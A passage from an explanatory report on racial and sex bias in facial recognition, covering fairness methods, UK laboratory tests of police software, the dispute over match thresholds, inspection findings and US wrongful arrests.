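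These gains look very large because the baseline was poor. A system with an accuracy of 0.99997 can hardly have a gap as large as 0.06, so the bias scores mostly reflect the rise in accuracy. The ten best entries still tended to produce more false positives and fewer false negatives for dark-skinned women. The area under the curve also covers every threshold, so two groups can have nearly the same area even when one group's false match rate is many times the other's at a strict threshold.

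### Equality by making people worse off

A method can close a gap by harming the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested established fairness methods on classifiers that detect features such as glasses in celebrity photographs, and compared accuracy for men and women. All of the established methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, and the gap shrank because the better-served sex lost more.

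The size of modern networks may explain why penalizing unequal error rates during training fails to close the gap. A large network can learn to label almost every training photograph correctly, so both groups have error rates near zero during training and the penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, where anything that makes the classifier more random also makes its error rates more equal, because random guessing is equally inaccurate for both groups.

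In a similar case from face matching, one method deliberately corrupts some of the identity labels on the better-served group's training photographs. When Dooley and colleagues applied it to one of their networks, the rank disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03, but the error rose from 3.25 to 5.20 per cent.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) develops the argument, attributing levelling down to maximising accuracy while enforcing equality between groups. If a network already performs as well as it can for the worse-off group, it can only achieve equality by making more errors for the other group. The paper acknowledges that this need not happen, for example when a model is too simple to treat groups differently.

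Zietlow and colleagues propose making accuracy in the worst-served group as high as possible. Their program repeatedly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on photographs kept out of training. An image generator then creates new faces for that group by blending similar photographs with the same label. In a test with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the labelled feature was present, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while the average fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent.

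In a smaller test with only men and women, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose slightly, from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent, and average accuracy also rose, but a standard measure of the gap worsened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Requiring a smaller gap would therefore have ruled out a classifier that was more accurate for the people the requirement was meant to protect.

The main reply to Zietlow and colleagues is that face matching does not always follow the pattern they describe. Contrastive training narrowed gaps while accepting more genuine pairs, and well-lit pictures raised scores in both groups. A stricter threshold for one group gives its members fewer false matches but more false rejections. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the system unlocks phones or searches for suspects.

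### From benchmarks to products

None of these studies measured the gap in a deployed product before and after adding a method. Dooley and colleagues leave real systems to future work. The contrastive method has been tried only on moderate-sized training sets, because the largest public ones lack reliable ethnic labels.

NIST's tests show that some commercial algorithms have small gaps, but not how the developers achieved them. Microsoft's product showed the clearest before-and-after improvement, following Gender Shades, but this was in gender classification, and outsiders cannot tell which of the company's changes was responsible. For face matching, the camera test provides the closest evidence because it used commercial equipment and real volunteers. A supplier that advertises a new mitigation method could provide the missing evidence by running the old and new versions on the same customer's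 photographs.

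## What happens when police use a system with unequal error rates

For years British police have searched for suspects with software whose false positive rate differs greatly between demographic groups. The software comes from Cognitec, a German company that is also supplying age estimation to the Home Office. Police use it to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images (photographs of people they have detained). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month, typically using a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera.

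### The Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Its 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, stated their own sex and ethnicity. The laboratory then searched for their photographs in a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. "Asian" here meant mostly South Asian.

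The table gives each group's false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| Group | Threshold 0.70 (%) | Threshold 0.75 (%) | Threshold 0.80 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Black women minus white women (points) | 56.7 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
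| Black women divided by white women | 4.8 | 12 | 99 |

As the threshold rises, the gap between the error rates for Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio grows from 5 to 99. The higher threshold is plainly better for Black women because their error rate falls. A campaigner who quotes the ratio at a threshold of 0.80 and an official who quotes the fall in the gap would both be describing the same software accurately. The bell-curve example at the start of this report shows the same pattern.

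The ratio of 99 is also imprecise. The laboratory ran roughly 800 such searches with photographs of white women, so a rate of 0.1 per cent means about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The gap is not in doubt, since the standard error on the Black women's rate was 2.6 percentage points. The difference between Black women and Black men was also highly statistically significant.

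At the higher threshold of 0.80, the software still found between 98.6 and 99.6 per cent of the people in each group who were in the database. At 0.90 it produced no false positives, but it missed 17 per cent of Black men and only 1 per cent of Asian men. These results came from sharp photographs of volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a still from a shop camera is usually much worse.

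### Whom police search for

In this kind of search, a false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. False candidates mostly share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, so who is at risk depends partly on whom police are looking for.

The laboratory measured this by counting whose photograph ranked first, at a threshold of 0.70, when the right person was not in the database. It first weighted the six groups equally, then by their numbers among people arrested in England and Wales.

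| Group | False top candidates, equal searches (%) | Share of arrests (%) | False top candidates, searches weighted by arrests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37 | 1 | 9 |
| Asian women | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Asian men | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| Black men | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| White women | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| White men | 4 | 69 | 29 |

Changing only the mix of searches cut Black women's share of the false candidates from 37 to 9 per cent and raised white men's from 4 to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the totals, but the algorithm still shifts errors from white men to Black women. When searches are weighted by arrests, Black women account for 1 per cent of the searches and 9 per cent of the false candidates, while white men account for 69 per cent of the searches and 29 per cent of the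 false candidates.

The calculation also assumed a balanced database, but the real one is unbalanced. If its 19 million images follow the arrest figures, about 190,000 show Black women, 6 times as many as in the test, and 13 million show white men, about 440 times as many as in the test. White men would therefore have far more potential lookalikes than they had in the test. The real gap could be much smaller than the one in the test, and it might even reverse at some thresholds. Nobody has published a test on the real database that would settle this.

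Officers' choices matter more directly when they photograph someone in the street and search with a phone, because a false match then harms the person they have stopped. *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises figures the Guardian published, reports that ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those the force scanned in this way in 2025, compared with 11 per cent of those arrested in the area and 7 per cent of the population. The force scanned only 271 people, 14 of them children, and it says it is reviewing its approach. At those rates an ethnic minority resident is about four times as likely as a white resident to be scanned, so even software with identical error rates for everyone would produce about four times as many false matches per head among ethnic minority residents.

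### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the Cognitec system's bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, according to its documents. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

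The police based their argument on usefulness. The documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office adds that nobody acts on the software's output alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence. On this view, checking a false candidate takes an officer a few minutes, which is a much smaller harm than missing a rapist who may attack someone else.

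Pete Fussey, a criminologist who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". Two regulators objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, called it "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that officials had not told it, despite regular meetings. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked that such research be published promptly in future.

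The fall from 56 to 14 per cent can't settle the argument because it measures lists of candidates, not correct identifications. Some of the lost lists would have contained the offender, while others would have contained only innocent people, which the change was meant to prevent. The council would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads to learn how many were useful, and it has not published such a study.

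A rough comparison suggests that most leads did not produce a correct identification. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* covers 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, nearly all of them in the national database, and about 2 per cent gave a positive match. If the same rate held across Britain, 25,000 searches a month would yield about 500 correct identifications. Those searches would produce 14,000 lists of possible matches at the lower threshold and 3,500 at the higher one. Scottish searches may not be typical, and the higher threshold would miss some of the 500. But police could have kept the higher threshold as the default and allowed a lower one for murders and rapes, with extra checks.

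The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but according to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where Black women's FPIR was at least 9.9 per cent. The summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but these appear to include the setting police use daily.

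### Live cameras and the meaning of "equitable"

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and an alert may lead an officer to stop someone within seconds. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. One reason, Computer Weekly reports, was that the force had not met its legal duty to consider whether the technology might discriminate. After the ruling, South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police commissioned the laboratory's first test, which examined NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC.

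For that test, the volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times, among real crowds in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but significantly more false alerts for Black volunteers at lower thresholds.

The National Physical Laboratory has since run the same videos through a rival product, Corsight Apollo 4. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a watchlist of 180,000 images, far more than police use, to produce enough errors to study. It then divided the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rate for watchlists of 18,000 and 1,800 images. Thresholds on Corsight's scale are not comparable with NEC's or Cognitec's.

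| Threshold | Volunteers with a false alert | FPIR, Black women (%) | FPIR, white men (%) | Equitable with 18,000 on the watchlist? | Equitable with 1,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 5.02 | 0.23 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 10 | 2.67 | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| 55 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |

The error rates in the table are for the full 180,000 images. A system could pass if the differences between groups were either statistically insignificant or too small to matter. The laboratory considered them too small to matter if even the worst-affected group had fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 people. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, suggests that limit.

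At threshold 50, the differences between groups were significant. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, Black women would have about 1 false alert in 375, so the system failed the laboratory's test of whether it was equitable. With 1,800, they would have 1 in 3,700, so it passed. A police force can therefore turn a pass into a fail by expanding its watchlist tenfold, even with the same software. The ratio between the false alert rates of Black women and white men is the same in both cases, so the laboratory's "equitable" means something close to "false alerts are rare for every group". That is a reasonable standard for a police camera, but it doesn't require equal error rates.

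At threshold 55 the system passed because the differences were not statistically significant, which is much less reassuring. Only three volunteers had false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published averages imply that the woman set off the system on five of her ten walks and each man on one. With so few people affected, the test could hardly have found a significant difference. Even if all three had been Black, a simple count of people would not have shown a significant difference from the white volunteers, because chance alone would produce that result about 6 per cent of the time and the usual cut-off is 5 per cent.

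The groups also ranked in much the same order at a threshold of 55 as at 50, where the laboratory did find a significant difference. Raising the threshold removed most of the errors, leaving too few to show whether the groups still differed. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit, but the standard error was as large as the estimate.

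Under such a rule, a tester who recruits fewer volunteers is more likely to declare a system equitable. A sounder method is to set the largest tolerable gap in advance and pass the system only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls below that limit. Recruiting fewer volunteers would then make the system less likely to pass, because the margin of error would be wider.

The Metropolitan Police reported that eight of the ten people its facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Black people make up less than a seventh of London's population. Even if half the people scanned had been Black, a system with equal error rates would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. The cameras may have stood in areas where more Black people live, and the watchlists may have contained many Black faces, so the figure doesn't show how much of the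 disparity the algorithm caused.

Computer Weekly reported that senior officers from London and South Wales told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they choose watchlist images by category of crime, not by assessing the threat each person poses. A watchlist built this way reproduces any demographic imbalance in arrests for that crime.

On the Corsight figures, at threshold 50 with a balanced watchlist of 18,000, Black men would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,700, which is within the limit. If Black men made up a third of the list instead of a sixth, and most false matches were with other Black men, their rate would double to about 1 in 850, which is over the limit. Black women, who fared worst in the test, would have a far lower false alert rate on a typical list, because few of the people on it would be women.

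Lighting and camera position had an effect of similar size. At threshold 55, the share of watchlist volunteers the system recognized ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, which may be why Black men had the highest recognition rate of any group.

Essex Police, which has used Corsight's software, paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported the pause in March 2026, the same month as the laboratory's report on Corsight. The software's laboratory pass at one threshold doesn't contradict the force's doubts about its own deployment, because cameras, settings and watchlists differ.

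### A replacement with no errors in the test

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' photographs. All 3,513 searches for people in the database ranked the right person first. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores separated all the correct matches from the wrong ones.

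The gaps return outside that range. At a threshold of 2,212, the FPIR was 3.8 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for Black men, a difference the laboratory found statistically insignificant. At 7,727, the software recognized 90.2 per cent of Black women and 95.3 per cent of Black men, a statistically significant difference. These gaps are still much smaller than Cognitec's at 0.80, where the FPIR was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

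It is unclear whether the error-free range would persist in real use. A blurred still lowers the scores of correct matches, and a database 100 times larger contains closer lookalikes, which raises the scores of wrong matches, so the range narrows from both ends. By the rule of thumb given earlier, zero false positives among 401 people is also compatible with a true FPIR of about 0.7 per cent, and the larger database could make that rate many times higher.

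In December 2025 the Home Office wrote, accurately, that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it was describing the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is not what the laboratory found. Under the same announcement, the algorithm will be available to forces only from 2027, although officials had earlier expected it to be in operation in 2026. Police will presumably keep using Cognitec until then.

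### Do officers catch the software's mistakes?

The Home Office's defence of the lower threshold depends on human checks, so in 2025 it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine them. The inspectors reported in November 2026 on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the searching of recorded images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a potential match. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match.

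Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Innocent people in those images can therefore still turn up as candidates. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often.

The Home Office had said policing was "confident" that training and guidance reliably protect the public from the bias. These findings undercut that claim, though they do not show that human checks usually fail. Wilding and Boffey report that, up to November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says officers don't always record their searches. If so, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred. Someone whom police question and release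 may also never learn that a search led officers to them.

According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, the inspection found that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. If that 74 per cent is comparable with the 2024 figure of 56 per cent, police are not using the stricter setting.

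The data protection regulator had reached similar conclusions. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that audits of five forces found inconsistent compliance, which was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras. Live cameras have had more scrutiny because they attract the protests and court cases.

A week before the inspectors reported, the government responded to a public consultation on the law. In the response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises legislation with specific powers and duties for police, and a single independent watchdog. According to the accompanying announcement, police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and the watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

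Webster welcomed the plan, but the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open, including who will judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The threshold dispute suggests that the law would also need to cover the threshold police use, because a duty to test for bias achieves little if a force can buy software that passes at one threshold and then run it at another.

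### Wrongful arrests in the United States

When the checks fail, police can arrest the wrong person. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search, seven of them Black. Four other known cases bring the total to at least 12 people, eight Black and four white. The true number is unknown because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software, and people who plead guilty to a lesser charge rarely find out.

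| Person arrested | Race | Picture police searched with | What should have stopped the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Black | Dark, grainy shop video | The witness who picked him out had seen only the video |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | Black | Photograph on a fake driving licence | He was about 30 miles away |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | Black | Blurred still of a man in a hood and mask | The victim had a brain injury, and a detective steered him towards Gatlin's photograph |
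| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Black | Petrol station video | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly so |
| Jason Vernau, Miami | White | Bank video | He was an ordinary customer, there at a different time from the fraudster |
| Trevis Williams, New York | Black | CCTV still | He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | White | Restaurant video | He lived some 300 miles away |
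| Angela Lipps, Fargo | White | Bank video | Her bank records placed her in Tennessee |

In the Jacksonville Beach case, police suspected a man of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The software gave Dillon's photograph a 93 per cent match, which is a similarity score, not a probability. Witnesses then picked him from a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

The line-up is the weak point in many of these cases. The software searches perhaps millions of photographs and returns the people who look most like the offender. If police then show a witness one of those people beside others chosen with less care, the witness will probably pick the closest lookalike too. The witness has mostly repeated the software's comparison, but officers treat the choice as a second piece of evidence. Better software makes this procedure more dangerous, because it finds more convincing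 lookalikes when the offender isn't in the database.

Checking height, pregnancy, whereabouts or the time on a video would probably have been enough to prevent every arrest in the table. Better photographs might have prevented the arrests of Robert Williams and Gatlin. A better algorithm would not have helped Vernau, because the software identified him correctly and police had the wrong man's picture. In the other cases, the effect of a better algorithm depends on whether the real offender was in the database, which is mostly unknown. If he wasn't, even an excellent algorithm would have returned someone innocent unless a strict threshold had left the list of matches empty.

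The officers' failures are therefore the best-documented cause. But in every case except Vernau's, the wrong name came from the software. Parks had no connection with the crime, and without the search no detective would have had a reason to check where he was that day.

Eight of the 12 victims were Black. Bias in the algorithms may well have contributed, since NIST found more false matches among Black Americans than among white Americans. But the count also reflects where police use the technology and on whom. Three of the eight were arrested in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black, and police there reported that at least 68 of their first 70 searches in 2020 were for Black suspects. Even an unbiased algorithm used that way would produce mostly Black victims. Without a count of searches by race, it's impossible to separate the two explanations using only these 12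 cases.

Detroit changed its rules in 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, and must first find independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The rule addresses the failure that recurs in the table and does not depend on the algorithm's error rates. The city's police chief said in 2020 that the software alone would name the wrong person about 96 per cent of the time.

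### Would equal accuracy be enough?

The British government, most police leaders and the software industry think the answer to unequal errors is better software, testing and supervision. The laboratory's results give them a strong argument, since on identical photographs Idemia's algorithm made no errors where Cognitec's made many. Supporters also cite benefits in Croydon, in south London, where the Home Office credits fixed live cameras with 173 arrests in about six months and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5 per cent fall in crime compared with the previous year. The arrest figure is solid, though some of those people might have been caught anyway. Without a similar area for comparison, the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras work.

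Opponents argue that accuracy should not decide whether police use face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Privacy International (2026), a British campaign group, told the government to ask first whether to deploy such systems at all, or whether less intrusive means would do, and to prohibit the most harmful ones.

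Opponents of police face recognition also object to it on privacy grounds. More accurate recognition would give the police a more complete record of who attended a demonstration or visited a mosque or an abortion clinic. Equal error rates don't address this objection, and people who make it sometimes weaken their position by relying on error statistics, which a new algorithm can make obsolete.

Who the police scan also matters. Nabil Hassein, a Black American programmer, argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that he had no reason to want software to recognize Black faces better when the police would use it against Black people. If officers scan ethnic minority residents four times as often as white residents, as in the South Wales figures, perfect software would eliminate the false matches but not the fourfold difference in stops and scans. It would also find a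 larger share of the wanted people among ethnic minority residents, even if both groups were equally likely to be wanted, because officers had scanned them more often.

Supporters can reply that this is an objection to how officers choose people, which police could correct without giving up the software. A live camera at least scans everyone who walks past, whereas an officer on patrol picks whom to stop. Refusing to use the technology also harms people, and the alternatives produce racial errors too. Eyewitnesses are worse at recognizing faces of other races, and their mistakes have sent many innocent people to prison. The important comparison is between police work with and without the software, and none of the laboratory's tests measured that.

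That reply is stronger for some uses than for others. A search for one suspect after a serious crime, with a strict threshold and independent evidence before any arrest, exposes relatively few people to error or surveillance. A camera in a shopping street scans thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything, and better accuracy makes it easier to justify installing more cameras. The government is paying to triple the number of live recognition vans in England and Wales. If that triples the number of people scanned, the false alert rate will have to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of wrongly flagged people the same.
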